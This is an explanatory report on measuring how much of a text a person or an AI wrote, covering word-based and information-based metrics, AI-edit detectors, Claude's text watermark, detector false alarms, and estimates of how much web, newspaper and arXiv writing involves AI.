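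To allow for such cases, the researchers added a human edit ratio, (HA + HD + GD) / (HA + HD + GP + GD), which counts deletions as human work. The same student scores 600/900, or 0.67. Eleven students in the study, whom the researchers call "Drafters", mostly worked this way and averaged 0.09 on the contribution ratio and 0.64 on the edit ratio. Oddly, though, deleting one's own essay raises the edit ratio. If the student had kept the draft and pasted the polished version below it, the score would be 300/600, or 0.5.

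Neither ratio measures where the ideas came from. One participant took ideas from ChatGPT's answer to the essay question and then wrote the essay independently. This student was in the group with the highest ratios, which averaged 0.98 and 0.95.

### Comparing meanings

BERTScore avoids the dependence on exact words. It uses a language model to turn each word into a list of numbers (a vector) that reflects its meaning in context, so "car" and "vehicle" get similar vectors. *Measuring Human Involvement in AI-Generated Text* defines human involvement with the "recall" version of the score:

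R = (1/|x|) Σᵢ maxⱼ (xᵢ · yⱼ)

xᵢ is the vector for the i-th word of the person's prompt x, and yⱼ is the vector for the j-th word of the generated text y. The dot product xᵢ · yⱼ is close to 1 when the two words mean nearly the same thing. For each word in the prompt, the formula takes the highest dot product with any word in the generated text, then averages these values. Raw scores usually fall between 0.3 and 1, so the researchers rescale them to run from 0 to 1.

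The researchers tested the measure on computer science abstracts. A prompt that only requested an abstract about AI scored 0%, a prompt containing several sentences of a real abstract scored 56.9%, and a human-written abstract scored 100%. Ten people also marked the words in 55 texts that they thought a person had contributed. The rank correlation between their judgments and the measure was 0.52 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship), or 0.64 after the researchers removed outliers. This agreement is only moderate, and because the judges marked words, the result is weak evidence that the measure captures meaning.

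The larger difficulty is that recall measures how much of the prompt survives in the text, not how much of the text came from the prompt. If a model expands one sentence into a thousand words and keeps everything in that sentence, recall can be high even though the model supplied nearly all the detail. The researchers also calculate precision, the reverse comparison, but they treat it as a measure of how much the model used the prompt.

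Matching words by meaning can also miss a reversed argument. When the grammar edit reversed the conclusion of the essay about self-driving cars, most of the surrounding words still had close matches, so the score would probably have stayed high.

### Measuring information

A word carries more information when a language model assigns it a lower probability. The information in bits is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability, so a word with a probability of one half carries one bit and a word with a probability of one eighth carries three. In the earlier example, the model gave "cars" a 45% chance, so the word carries about 1.15 bits. If the student's notes mention a car ban and raise that chance to 90%, only about 0.15 bits remain, so the notes supplied one bit.

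Xie, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, add this up over a whole text:

human share = (I(y) − I(y|x)) / I(y)

The human share of a text can be measured as the fraction of its information that the person's input accounts for. If x is the input and y is the model's output, the share is (I(y) − I(y|x)) / I(y), where I(y) is the information in the output when the model has no input and I(y|x) is the information that remains once the model has x. For example, if a text carries 400 bits under the model without the person's notes and 100 bits with them, the notes account for 300 bits, and the human share is 300/400, or 75%.

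To test the measure, they took 2,000 items each from news articles, scientific abstracts, patent abstracts and poems. Six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, then polished the full texts and wrote new ones from progressively less human input: a summary, a title or, except for poems, a subject of two to four words. In every category, the scores fell as the human input decreased, and requests for a formal, informal or vivid style made little difference. The order was the same when Llama 3 or Mixtral, another open model, scored text from the other models, which is useful because commercial chatbots often do not reveal their probabilities.

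Three annotators then judged which example in each of 1,500 pairs had more human input, and they agreed with the measure in 95.93% of pairs. The team had selected only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, so the comparison left out the pairs that were closest in score. In real ChatGPT conversations, a request to rewrite a user's story in the second person scored 92.86%, while a request for a 50-word description of an animal that is half elephant and half mouse scored 16.14%.

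### Raising the score

Xie and colleagues tried to inflate their own measure by telling the model to choose rare words or to mimic human writing, but neither instruction had much effect. In *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, Amin, Lu and Yin (2026) raised average scores by 13 to 27 points out of 100, depending on the model, with a simple change to the prompt that added nothing to the substance of a news article. Scores rose in 2,040 of 2,100 comparisons across seven models.

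The measure is vulnerable because it weights each passage by how hard it is to guess. If the model can copy a very hard-to-guess passage from the prompt, the person gets a lot of credit for it, whether or not it matters to the article. This also happens without any cheating when a prompt contains an unusual name or a long quotation. Amin and colleagues also point out that the original tests could not expose this weakness, because the prompts with more information always had more human substance.

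The measure also gives substantial credit for little human input. When Amin and colleagues repeated the original test on 30 news articles with a small Llama model, the average scores were 0.85 for polishing, 0.71 for a summary, 0.54 for a title and 0.49 for a subject. Someone who typed only a subject of a few words therefore received nearly half the credit for the article. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Value Over Language Model*, attribute this to the comparison with a model that has no input. Even the least informative request tells the model what kind of text to write and roughly what about, so part of the credit is for stating the task.

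Their alternative compares a text with what a model could write from the task description alone, which for a news article is the headline. A model reduces the article to a list of facts, then rebuilds an article from them. The procedure removes facts until the rebuilt article is no more surprising than one the model wrote from the headline. The score is the share of facts removed. Among 100 news articles, the median score was 0.7 for those that people wrote and 0 for those the model generated.

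This approach handles translation well. The human articles' average results stayed close to those of the originals after a model translated them into German or Korean and back, or condensed them to bullet points and expanded them again. But articles by a different model received some credit for human originality, as did machine-written articles that a paraphrasing program had reworded.

School essays scored lower than news articles, which Sharma and colleagues attribute to students using fewer little-known facts. A student could therefore write every word of an essay about closing the main street and still get a low score, because a model could have made the same points. The same essay could also score lower if tested with a more knowledgeable model, even though its origin hasn't changed.

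### Two measures on three test cases

The polished essay, the translated essay and the article from notes show how much the human share of a text can differ between word counts and information. Suppose each final text has 500 words and carries 1,000 bits of information. The numbers in the table are hypothetical, but the information shares for polishing and notes are close to the averages that Amin and colleagues found for polishing and summaries.

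| Test case | Words kept from the person's input | Bits left once the model has the input | Human share by words | Human share by information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished essay | 300 | 150 | 60% | 85% |
| Translated essay | 0 | 200 | 0% | 80% |
| Article from notes, before editing | 50 | 300 | 10% | 70% |

The translation keeps none of the Portuguese words, but a model given the original can predict most of the English version. The remaining 200 bits come from choosing among several good ways to translate each sentence. BERTScore should also rate a translation highly if the metric uses a model trained on both languages, though the test on scientific abstracts used an English-only model.

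In the third case, the person then edits the draft. If they replace 100 of the model's words, their share by word count rises from 10% to 30%. The information formula has no term for this work because it compares the person's input with the model's output. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that editing and selecting AI output may be significant creative work.

A one-sentence prompt can also contain an article's whole idea but account for few of its bits. Suppose the student asks a chatbot to argue that closing the main street would save its shops, and this request saves the model 150 bits. The human share is 50% if the result is a 300-bit paragraph, but 10% if it is a 1,500-bit article making the same argument. In experiments by Xie and colleagues, longer texts generated from the same title received lower scores.

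### Why a measure cannot set the threshold

With a threshold of 50%, only the polished essay in the table counts as human-originated when measured by words, but all three texts do when measured by information. At 75%, none of them qualifies by words, but the polished and translated essays still qualify by information. In the test with 30 news articles, the average article that a model wrote from a title alone would pass a 50% threshold.

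More accurate measurement would not settle where to put the threshold, because that depends on who is using the measurement and which mistake matters more to them. The translated essay, for instance, might satisfy a teacher assessing arguments but not a developer collecting samples of English prose. *Measuring Human Involvement in AI-Generated Text* leaves the threshold to the instructor, who might treat anything over 20% AI involvement as cheating.

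Surveying people would not produce a neutral threshold either. According to *Who Shaped What?* (2026), research on creative work shows that people judge contributions by more than the amount of human or AI activity. In a survey cited by Sharma and colleagues, knowledge workers gave AI less credit than they gave a human partner for an equivalent contribution.

Some researchers prefer not to calculate an overall share. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) proposes a report on AI-assisted research that lists each point where the work changed direction and what the person and the AI contributed. The report gives no total because a conceptual correction, thousands of lines of generated code and the final decision to accept a result have no common unit. The method in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026) also works from the conversation, separating actions that shape goals or requirements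 from actions that carry them out. For the article from notes, such a report could credit the person with the argument and the model with the drafting.

### The records these measures need

Measures based on a text's history need records that web crawlers do not collect. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, saved participants' text every five seconds, along with their complete AI conversations. In their short-story experiment, 91% of the writers with AI access asked for at least one complete draft, but most did not submit it unchanged. A website that published one of these stories would have only the final version. The chatbot company would have the prompts and drafts, but usually not the edits the writer made elsewhere.

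An incomplete record of the prompt can change a text's measured human share from high to low. Amin and colleagues manipulated prompts by adding text to an ordinary request, then scored the resulting articles twice, once with the full prompt and once with only the ordinary request. For one model, the average human share of the same articles was 85% with the full prompt and 15% with only the request.

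Even a complete conversation does not show who wrote the prompt, since a person can paste in notes that another chatbot produced. Suppose the human contribution is 80% if the person wrote the notes and 0% if a chatbot did, and the record is the same in both cases. Any estimate from that record alone must be wrong by at least 40 points in one of the cases, and a better model cannot lower that minimum. Amin and colleagues therefore want claims about who contributed what to rest on revision histories, authenticated chat logs or Content Credentials.

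## Can AI editing be detected in a finished text?

Essays collected from the web usually come without the prompts and drafts needed to measure the human share. Two methods need only the finished text. A text detector estimates from the wording whether, or how much, AI was involved. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a model leaves in its output, and someone with the right key can test for it.

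Developers have to label a detector's training and test examples, so they need a rule for what counts as AI text. According to *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026), datasets and detectors often use their own criteria, sometimes without stating them. The newest detectors use quite different labeling rules, each of which is in effect a definition of AI-edited text.

### From yes or no to a score

Early detectors of chatbot text labeled a text as either human or AI. Some use a language model to assign a probability to each word, and flag the text if its words are too easy to predict. Others are classifiers trained on thousands of human and AI examples. Developers can get these examples easily by taking human writing from before ChatGPT and asking a model to write on the same subjects. An essay that a person wrote and a chatbot polished doesn't fit either category.

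Some detectors, including the commercial GPTZero, have added a third class for mixed text. But with three classes, an essay with five corrected commas still falls into the same class as one that a chatbot rewrote from start to finish.

Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025), in *EditLens*, replaced the classes with a score from 0 (human) to 1 (fully AI). They had three commercial models edit human texts that predate chatbots, using prompts that ranged from fixing grammar to rewriting everything in different words. A separate program then turned each original and its edited version into vectors that represent their meaning, much as BERTScore does for single words. The cosine distance between the two vectors, d, is 0 when they point the same way and grows as the meanings diverge. The training label is

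score = (d − 0.03) / (0.15 − 0.03)

Any distance up to 0.03 scores 0, because the researchers judged such edits too small to affect authorship. Any distance of 0.15 or more scores 1, because that value best separated heavy edits from texts that a model had written from scratch. Distances in between are scored in proportion, so 0.06 scores 0.25. If a chatbot changes a person's essay enough to reach 0.15, the essay gets the same label as one that no person drafted. After training, EditLens reads only the finished text and estimates the score that a comparison with the original would have given.

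In sorting texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated, EditLens was right 90.2% of the time, against 74.7% for GPTZero and 73.0% for Pangram, a commercial detector built to give a yes-or-no answer. EditLens did somewhat worse on business emails, which it had not seen in training. The comparison favours EditLens because the test texts came from the same collection as its training data. Three of the four EditLens researchers work for Pangram Labs.

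They also ran human texts through nine of Grammarly's ready-made AI commands. "Fix any mistakes" produced the lowest scores, while "Summarize this" and "Make it more detailed" produced the highest. The ranking is consistent with two points in the EU guidelines, which exempt grammar correction and require a mark on summaries.

Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, independently tested EditLens on 273,420 AI-edited texts. On the same kind of ranking score as in the image tests, where 0.5 is no better than chance, EditLens scored 0.97 at separating human from edited text and 0.85 at separating edited from generated text. A simple classifier based on 14 features of style, such as variety of vocabulary, scored 0.80 on the first task and 0.98 on the second.

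Generated text used a clearly more varied vocabulary than human text. Editing barely changed the variety, but it lowered the share of content words such as nouns and verbs. When texts were sorted into human, edited and generated, misclassified edited text was mostly labeled human and seldom generated. AI-edited text is therefore not a halfway point between human and generated text. All three editing models were open, and one left a different trace from the other two, so these patterns may not hold for every chatbot.

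### Labels taken from the prompt

Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship*, object to scores like that of EditLens. They argue that AI involvement is a property of how someone wrote a text, which a detector's output cannot directly recover. They therefore label each text by the prompt behind it, in four classes:

- human-written, with no AI involvement;
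- low involvement, where the model rewrites sentence by sentence and changes only the surface;
- high involvement, where the model gets the whole text and may restructure it;
- fully AI-generated, where the model gets a short opening and writes the rest.

Their classifier correctly classified between 73% and 99.7% of texts. Accuracy was lowest for introductions to computer science papers processed by GPT-4o and highest for five-sentence stories processed by Claude Sonnet 4. For news articles, it was about 98% when the same model had produced the training and test texts, and 90% to 94% when different models had.

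A label based on the prompt does not show how much the model changed the text. Zhao and colleagues looked for the edit distance that best separated low from high AI involvement. With GPT-4o, that distance was 0.23 for news articles but 0.61 for the short stories. A story could therefore count as "low involvement" after changes that would put a news article well inside the "high" class.

*Beyond the Final Actor* (2026) also uses four classes, but separates who created a text from who edited it. This distinction is close to Amazon's rule, which bases the label on who wrote the first draft. The method tries to identify the creator from the text's logical structure and the editor from the style of its smaller units. It outperformed twelve other methods.

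### Marking single words

Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *MIXDETECT*, labeled single words rather than larger units of text. They align each edited text with its original and give each word in the edited text a value. A word kept from the original gets 0, an inserted word gets 1, and a substituted word gets a value in between that rises as its meaning in context moves away from that of the word it replaced. MixDetect learns to estimate these values from the edited text alone.

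Bao and colleagues score a whole text by multiplying scope (the share of words edited) by intensity (the average strength of those edits). If a chatbot replaces 40 words of a 100-word paragraph with close synonyms, at an intensity of 0.25, the score is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10. If it only inserts ten new words into a 90-word paragraph, at an intensity of 1, the finished text has 100 words and the score is 0.1 × 1 = 0.10. The word-level marks distinguish these cases, although the overall score does not.

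Deletions get no label because the deleted words are no longer in the text. If a model removes "not" from the sentence "The council should not close the street", every remaining word counts as the person's own, but the sentence now means the opposite.

MixDetect's ranking score for telling edited words from untouched ones was 0.885. On the three-way test, its F1 score was 0.916, compared with 0.881 for a small version of EditLens. F1 combines the share of a class's items that a detector finds with the share of its findings that are correct. Bao and colleagues also checked whether MixDetect reacts to any kind of revision. Essays that people had revised themselves scored 0.011 on average both before and after revision, while AI-edited versions of the same essays scored 0.594. The researchers still warn against using MixDetect as the only basis for a decision about authorship or misconduct.

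### Nine versions of the same text

These tests mostly use texts that a model edited once. *Operation-Guided Progressive Human-to-AI Text Transformation Benchmark* (Bsharat, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces OpAI-Bench, a test that follows texts through repeated editing. Models revised 15,722 human documents (student essays, news articles, government reports and scientific abstracts) eight times each, always working from the previous version. The revisions used five kinds of edit and covered a growing share of the sentences.

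A sentence counts as AI-edited if a model has changed even one word of it, and a document counts as AI-involved if it has at least one such sentence. The table shows results for two older detectors, RADAR and Fast-DetectGPT, and for the chatbot model Claude Haiku 4.5, which judged each sentence separately.

| Version | Latest edit | Sentences edited by AI | Essays flagged by RADAR | News articles flagged by Fast-DetectGPT | Essay sentences Claude Haiku judged correctly |
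|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 0% | 28.8% | 47.7% | 91.2% |
| 1 | Polish | 15% | 33.7% | 48.5% | 77.2% |
| 2 | Paraphrase | 25% | 36.2% | 32.4% | 74.7% |
| 3 | Change style | 40% | 45.2% | 29.9% | 75.0% |
| 4 | Compress | 50% | 42.8% | 22.2% | 62.9% |
| 5 | Expand | 60% | 49.4% | 22.4% | 69.8% |
| 6 | Change style | 75% | 53.1% | 20.8% | 75.2% |
| 7 | Paraphrase | 90% | 52.5% | 18.2% | 66.0% |
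| 8 | Polish | 100% | 55.8% | 23.9% | 64.3% |

Partly edited texts can be harder to judge than texts that AI has left alone or edited throughout. On essays, Claude Haiku was least accurate when AI had edited half the sentences. On scientific abstracts the drop was clearer and came when AI had edited a quarter of the sentences. Haiku judged 49% of sentences correctly in those abstracts, compared with 53% in the originals and 72% in abstracts where AI had edited every sentence.

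Models had also just compressed the half-edited version, so Bsharat and colleagues ran further tests that varied one factor at a time. Compressed text was generally harder to detect than expanded text with the same share of edited sentences. This may be because shortening a sentence mostly removes words, so most of the remaining words are the human writer's.

Fast-DetectGPT flagged almost the same share of untouched news articles as of articles with early AI edits, although Bsharat and colleagues credit it with detecting those edits. It flagged fully AI-edited articles only half as often as human ones. Detectors that the team trained on the benchmark itself were more stable, but the comparison did not include EditLens. Real writers don't edit on a fixed schedule, so the exact shape of the detection curves matters less than the finding that detection does not improve steadily as AI edits more.

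### False alarms

Detectors also flag text written without AI. In an early test described in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), seven detectors together misclassified more than half of a set of English-test essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated, but made almost no mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. Many detectors look for predictable word choices, which writers with smaller vocabularies tend to make more often. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), the detector company Turnitin replied that its false alarms differed significantly between native and non-native writers only in texts below its 300-word minimum. The same paper reports anecdotal evidence that autistic writers face this problem too.

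In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran thirteen publicly available detectors on a much larger collection of 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native writers, and on a version of each that a professional editor had corrected. Nearly all the manuscripts from 2018 to 2022 were written before ChatGPT, so almost any flag on them is a false alarm.

| Detector | Original manuscripts flagged | After a human editor's corrections |
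|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The same human corrections halved one detector's false alarms and raised another's, so these programs partly measure how polished the writing is. The study has no manuscripts by native writers for comparison, so it cannot show how much worse non-native writers fare. It also used each detector's default settings, and a detector that flags everything may just have the wrong threshold. RADAR flagged 88% of these manuscripts but under 1% of the human abstracts in OpAI-Bench. A detector with few false alarms can still be inaccurate. Binoculars flagged almost none of the manuscripts, but in the tests by Thai and colleagues it was right only 48.5% of the time in the three-way sort.

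Thai and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Shoumik Saha and Soheil Feizi, which found that yes-or-no detectors often flag AI-polished writing as AI-generated. On the data from that paper, Pangram gave nearly every text a score close to 0 or 1, while EditLens scores rose gradually with the amount of polishing. Whether a flag on a polished essay is an error depends on the rule. It would be a false alarm under Springer Nature's policy, which exempts AI copy editing, but correct under the Authors Guild's if a chatbot had rewritten whole sentences.

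### A watermark in the choice of words

A watermark does not depend on style. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes the watermark the company uses to comply with the EU's AI Act. It is based on Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. When "The council should close the main street to" could continue with "cars" or "traffic", a language model normally picks between them at random. With the watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine the pick. The words still look random to a reader, but someone with the key can check whether the choices in a text match the key more often than expected by chance.

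Watermarking uses a key to choose among plausible words as the AI writes, so it cannot mark a word that has no alternative, such as the "4" after "2 + 2 =". Factual passages and computer code therefore carry a weaker watermark than other writing.

The signal grows with the model's share of the word choices. As a simplified example, suppose an essay has 200 places where two words would do equally well, and the key selects one of them each time. A person who writes the essay alone matches the key about 100 times by chance, and seldom more than 115.

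- Proofreading: the student asks Claude to fix the grammar and nothing else, and it settles 10 of the 200 choices. The expected number of matches is 10 + 95 = 105, which luck could easily produce.
- Heavy rewriting: Claude settles 120 of the choices. The expected number is 120 + 40 = 160, far beyond luck.
- Translation: Claude settles all 200, and all 200 match.

Real choices are rarely so even, so a real test needs more text to reach the same confidence. A translation also leaves Claude fewer open choices than a freely written essay, because the original rules out many words. But Anthropic counts every word of a translation as Claude's choice, and a text of reasonable length should carry a clear mark.

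A chatbot usually regenerates the whole essay to proofread it, but the original words are then so probable that the watermark key has almost no effect on which words it chooses. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported that a mark might show up even on text that Claude had only proofread. That is possible in a long text with many corrections, but Anthropic's explanation suggests that light proofreading will seldom leave enough of a mark to detect.

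### Marked by the model, exempt under the law

The European Commission's final guidelines do not require providers to mark translations, and the law firm Stephenson Harwood lists translation among the exceptions, alongside standard editing. Claude's translations carry the watermark anyway, which is allowed because the exemption makes marking optional. But the watermark and the exemption imply different definitions of human-originated text. A human-written essay translated by Claude is marked because Claude chose the words, while exempting it makes sense only if what matters is whether the translation preserves the author's meaning.

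The EU's test and watermark detection can also disagree in the other direction. A grammar correction that reverses an essay's conclusion by adding a single "not" should be marked under the EU's test, but one word is far too little text for a watermark to be detected.

Someone who treats every watermarked text as synthetic would therefore exclude the student's translated essay about the main street, even though the argument is entirely the student's and the law does not require the essay to be marked.

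### What a result shows about human origin

A detected watermark is strong evidence that the model contributed to the wording, but it cannot distinguish a text that Claude wrote from one that it heavily edited. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the ideas, text or data may come from someone else, and the content may have changed after Claude processed it. Failure to detect a watermark is much weaker evidence that AI was not used. The text may be too short or predate Anthropic's marking, or it may come from another company's model, which has a different key or no text watermark. Google marks text from its Gemini app, but when Search Engine Journal compared the companies in 2026, OpenAI's list of supported formats included images and audio but not text.

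Anthropic now watermarks output from many current and older models, but few people can check for the watermark. Its detector is available only to groups such as regulators, news media, fact-checkers, researchers and educational organisations, and to some businesses that need to check their own output.

How likely a detector's flag is to be correct depends on how common AI editing is among the texts it checks. In tests by Shan and colleagues, a version of EditLens caught 91% of AI-edited texts (its sensitivity) and left 95% of human texts unflagged (its specificity). If a teacher used it to check 1,000 essays, 100 of them edited by AI, it would flag 91 of those and 45 of the other 900, so a third of the 136 flagged essays would be false alarms. If AI had edited half of the essays, about 5% of the flags would be false.

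In the first case, only 9 of the 864 unflagged essays would be AI-edited. That share could be higher for lightly edited essays, because most of the edited texts in that test had been changed substantially, and detection gets harder as edits get lighter. Neither method can detect borrowed ideas, so a student who asks a chatbot for arguments and then writes the essay alone should pass both tests.

### The five text cases

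The detector column applies to a program like EditLens, and the watermark column applies if the AI tool is Claude in every case except the ordinary spellchecker.

| Test case | Likely detector result | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Spellchecked essay | Human | None |
| Autocomplete email | Probably human | Probably too little text to detect |
| Polished essay | Anywhere from human to fully AI, depending on the changes | Detectable if the rewording is extensive |
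| Translated essay | Uncertain | Detectable |
| Article from notes | AI-generated, or AI-edited after thorough revision by the person | Detectable in the model's draft |

EditLens's score for the translated essay is uncertain because none of its training prompts asked for a translation into another language. If the program that compares meanings handles both languages well, the label rule would count a faithful translation as human, since its meaning would be close to the original's. But EditLens is given only the English text, in which the translating model chose the wording, so it might give a high score.

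The detector and Amazon's rule treat the article from notes differently. Thai and colleagues found that when human experts edited AI answers, the EditLens score fell in 88.9% of cases, by 0.33 on average. Amazon would still class all of those texts as AI-generated.

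## How much published writing now involves AI?

A detector's flag is more likely to be right where AI text is common, as it now is on the web. Visokay, Pan and colleagues estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) that 23.6% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

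Other recent measurements of the share of published writing that involves AI range from 9% to 50%. Much of this spread comes from what the researchers counted. Some looked at everything now online and others only at new writing. Some counted texts that AI had substantially edited, while others counted a text only if most of it came from AI.

### Five million pages

Visokay and colleagues sampled pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of roughly monthly snapshots of the open web, using all 71 snapshots from January 2019 to August 2026. A purely random sample would contain few pages from the best-known sites, so they divided the sites in each snapshot into six tiers by PageRank, a score that rises with the number and importance of the sites linking to a site. They took all of the roughly 900 sites in the top tier and a random selection from the others, then picked pages at random within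 each site. They weighted the results so that each kind of page counted in proportion to its share of the archive.

The sample includes only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, about 80 English words, because detectors are unreliable on very short passages. That left 5.1 million pages. Few are social media posts, since most posts are too short and many require a login, which the crawler cannot get past.

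AI text was least common on the most linked-to sites. In August 2026 it appeared on 11.6% of pages in the top tier, which includes WordPress.org, Harvard and the *Financial Times*, and on 27.5% in the bottom tier, which includes a dog-walking service in Louisville and a French roofing contractor. The two lowest tiers hold about 70% of the pages and account for 79% of the growth since 2021. The share was 29.5% on .com sites but about 6% on .edu and .gov sites, and most of that gap remained when the team compared pages of similar language, length and link rank. The share was 32.8% on pages only in English and 17.0% on pages with no English.

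These figures count pages, so a page written entirely by a model counts the same as one it only edited. There is also no sharp threshold for how much AI text triggers a flag. In a test on essays people wrote with a chatbot's help, the main detector flagged at least a quarter of those in which the chatbot had produced less than a quarter of the text.

### From flags to shares

Nobody can check who wrote a random web page from 2026, but a page from 2019 was almost certainly not written by a chatbot. Visokay and colleagues therefore treated the 30 snapshots from before 2022 as human writing and counted almost every flag on them as a false alarm. Their main detector was the open version of EditLens, which scores the extent of AI editing. They had set its cut-off so that it flagged 1% of human text in standard test collections. It flagged 4.5% of the pre-2022 pages written only in English and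 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language.

The false alarms clustered on particular sites, which suggests that page templates triggered them. To check that they were false alarms, the team ran a commercial detector from the same developer on 20,100 of the old pages, and it flagged two.

A raw flag rate combines the AI pages that a detector catches, which depend on its sensitivity, with the human pages that it wrongly flags, which depend on its specificity:

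flag rate = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which epidemiologists devised for imperfect medical screening tests:

true share = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a detector flags 28% of all pages and catches 90% of AI pages (a sensitivity of 0.90). If it also wrongly flags 5% of human pages (a specificity of 0.95), the true share of AI pages is (0.28 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or about 27%. If it wrongly flags 10% (a specificity of 0.90), the true share is (0.28 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10), or 22.5%, which is about 4.5 points lower.

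The correction matters most where AI text is rare. A detector with a specificity of 0.95 wrongly flags 5% of human-written pages, so a flag rate of 6% means that only about 1% of the pages involve AI. The detector wrongly flagged 28.5% of the bilingual pages, so a flag rate of 28% there would be no evidence of AI text.

The share of pages the detector flags can also understate AI use. It caught only 36% of AI writing in non-English test texts. If it flagged 10% of a set of such pages and wrongly flagged 1% of the human-written ones, the true share of AI-written pages would be about 25%.

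Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this correction, a statistical model that estimates the detectors' error rates and the share of AI text together, with different false-alarm rates for different kinds of page. The model is weakest after 2022, because nobody has a set of web pages from that period known to be human-written. A rise in flags could mean more AI text or more detector mistakes, for instance because people have picked up chatbots' phrasing. The team allowed the error rates to change once after the old snapshots. Under fifteen versions of that assumption, the estimate for August 2026 stayed between 22.3% and 24.2%. With no change allowed, it rose to 27.7%, though that version fitted the data much worse.

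The published error range, 22.9% to 24.4%, therefore looks a little too narrow. The estimate also rests largely on one program, EditLens. The team ran a second detector, Binoculars, on pages containing English, but it was nearly useless on ordinary web pages. Binoculars had caught 36% to 73% of the AI text in the English test collections, but it flagged only 8% to 13% of the web pages that EditLens flagged in the latest snapshots. If a detector can do so much worse on the web than in tests, EditLens may also miss more AI text than its test results suggest.

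### New pages and existing pages

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) used the same archive and open detector in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a study for the Pew Research Center. They found significant signs of AI on 10% of English-language pages from July 2026, less than a third of the figure Visokay and colleagues give for English pages a month later.

Several choices contributed to the gap. Bestvater and colleagues reported the raw flag rate, with no correction for missed AI text. Visokay and colleagues left out pages with little text and found AI about twice as often on long pages as on short ones. They calculate that their detector would have flagged roughly 13% to 19% of English pages if they had kept them all. They say this range brackets Pew's figure, but Pew's 10% is below it, so part of the gap remains.

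The cut-off probably explains some of the rest. The Pew Research Center counted a page if its EditLens score was at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. This cut-off brought Pew's totals close to those of Pangram's commercial detector and flagged only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. Under the EditLens training formula, a score of 0.2 corresponds to a distance of 0.054 between the meanings of the original and edited text, so light edits should score lower.

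Pew's 10% covers everything on the web in July 2026, including pages written long before chatbots existed. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, the share involving AI was 35%. For example, if 700 of 1,000 pages are older than ChatGPT, and AI was involved in 35% of the other 300 and none of the old ones, it was involved in 105 pages, or 10.5% of the total. The 35% is less reliable than the 10% because only 10% to 15% of pages have a publication date in their code, and those pages are not a random sample.

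Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, also found about 35%, for English-language websites that were new in mid-2025. They sampled pages from the Internet Archive, took the earliest saved copy of each and ran the detector on its longest paragraph. This method would count the articles described earlier, in which a chatbot wrote one paragraph in ten, only if the chatbot's paragraph was the longest.

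The highest figure comes from the marketing firm Graphite, which estimates in *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* that half of new English-language articles in early 2026 were primarily AI-generated. Graphite took 55,400 articles with publication dates from Common Crawl and averaged the results of three detectors. With two of them, it counted an article if AI accounted for more than half of the text, and for Pangram that share included AI-assisted passages. The sample contains only articles and lists of at least 100 words, a kind of page that companies produce in bulk to attract search traffic. It excludes the shop pages, company profiles and forum threads that make up much of the web.

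Graphite found that AI's share of new articles had stayed near 50% since early 2025, while Visokay and colleagues found that growth in its share across all pages sped up in the same period. Both can be right, because a crawler collects old pages as well as new ones, and the overall share can keep rising after the share among new pages levels off. Suppose, using an invented rate, that new pages replace a random fifth of the archive each year. While 30% of new pages and 5% of existing ones involve AI, the overall share grows by 0.2 × (30 − 5) = 5 points a year. Once the shares are 50% and 10%, it grows by 0.2 × (50 − 10) = 8 points a year. If the share among new pages stayed at 50%, this growth would slow only later, as the whole archive approached 50%.

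### Newspapers and research papers

AI text is rarer in newspapers. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran a Pangram detector on 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online between June and September 2025. The detector labelled 9.1% of them AI-generated or mixed. The rate was 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones, and it was highest for subjects such as weather and technology. The researchers checked 200 flagged articles by hand, and only seven disclosed the use of AI.

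For scientific papers, the result depends heavily on which part of the paper researchers test. In *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, Elazar and Antoniak (2026) ran the AI detector Pangram on papers from arXiv, a public server where researchers post their work. It flagged the abstracts of 43.3% of computer science review papers from 2025, which survey existing research, and 23.3% of other papers. When they ran it on the full text of the flagged papers, the shares fell to 26% and 16%. Some authors apparently use AI for the abstract and write the rest themselves. But the researchers did not test the full text of papers with unflagged abstracts, so they would have missed any with a human-written abstract and an AI-written body.

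They also used a method that estimates the share of AI text in a whole group of abstracts from their adjectives. It detected AI in 13.1% of review papers from 2020 to 2022, almost certainly by mistake, so they applied the Rogan-Gladen correction. The corrected figures for 2025 were 28.2% for reviews and 18.9% for other papers. For reviews, the two methods differ by 15 points on the same kind of text.

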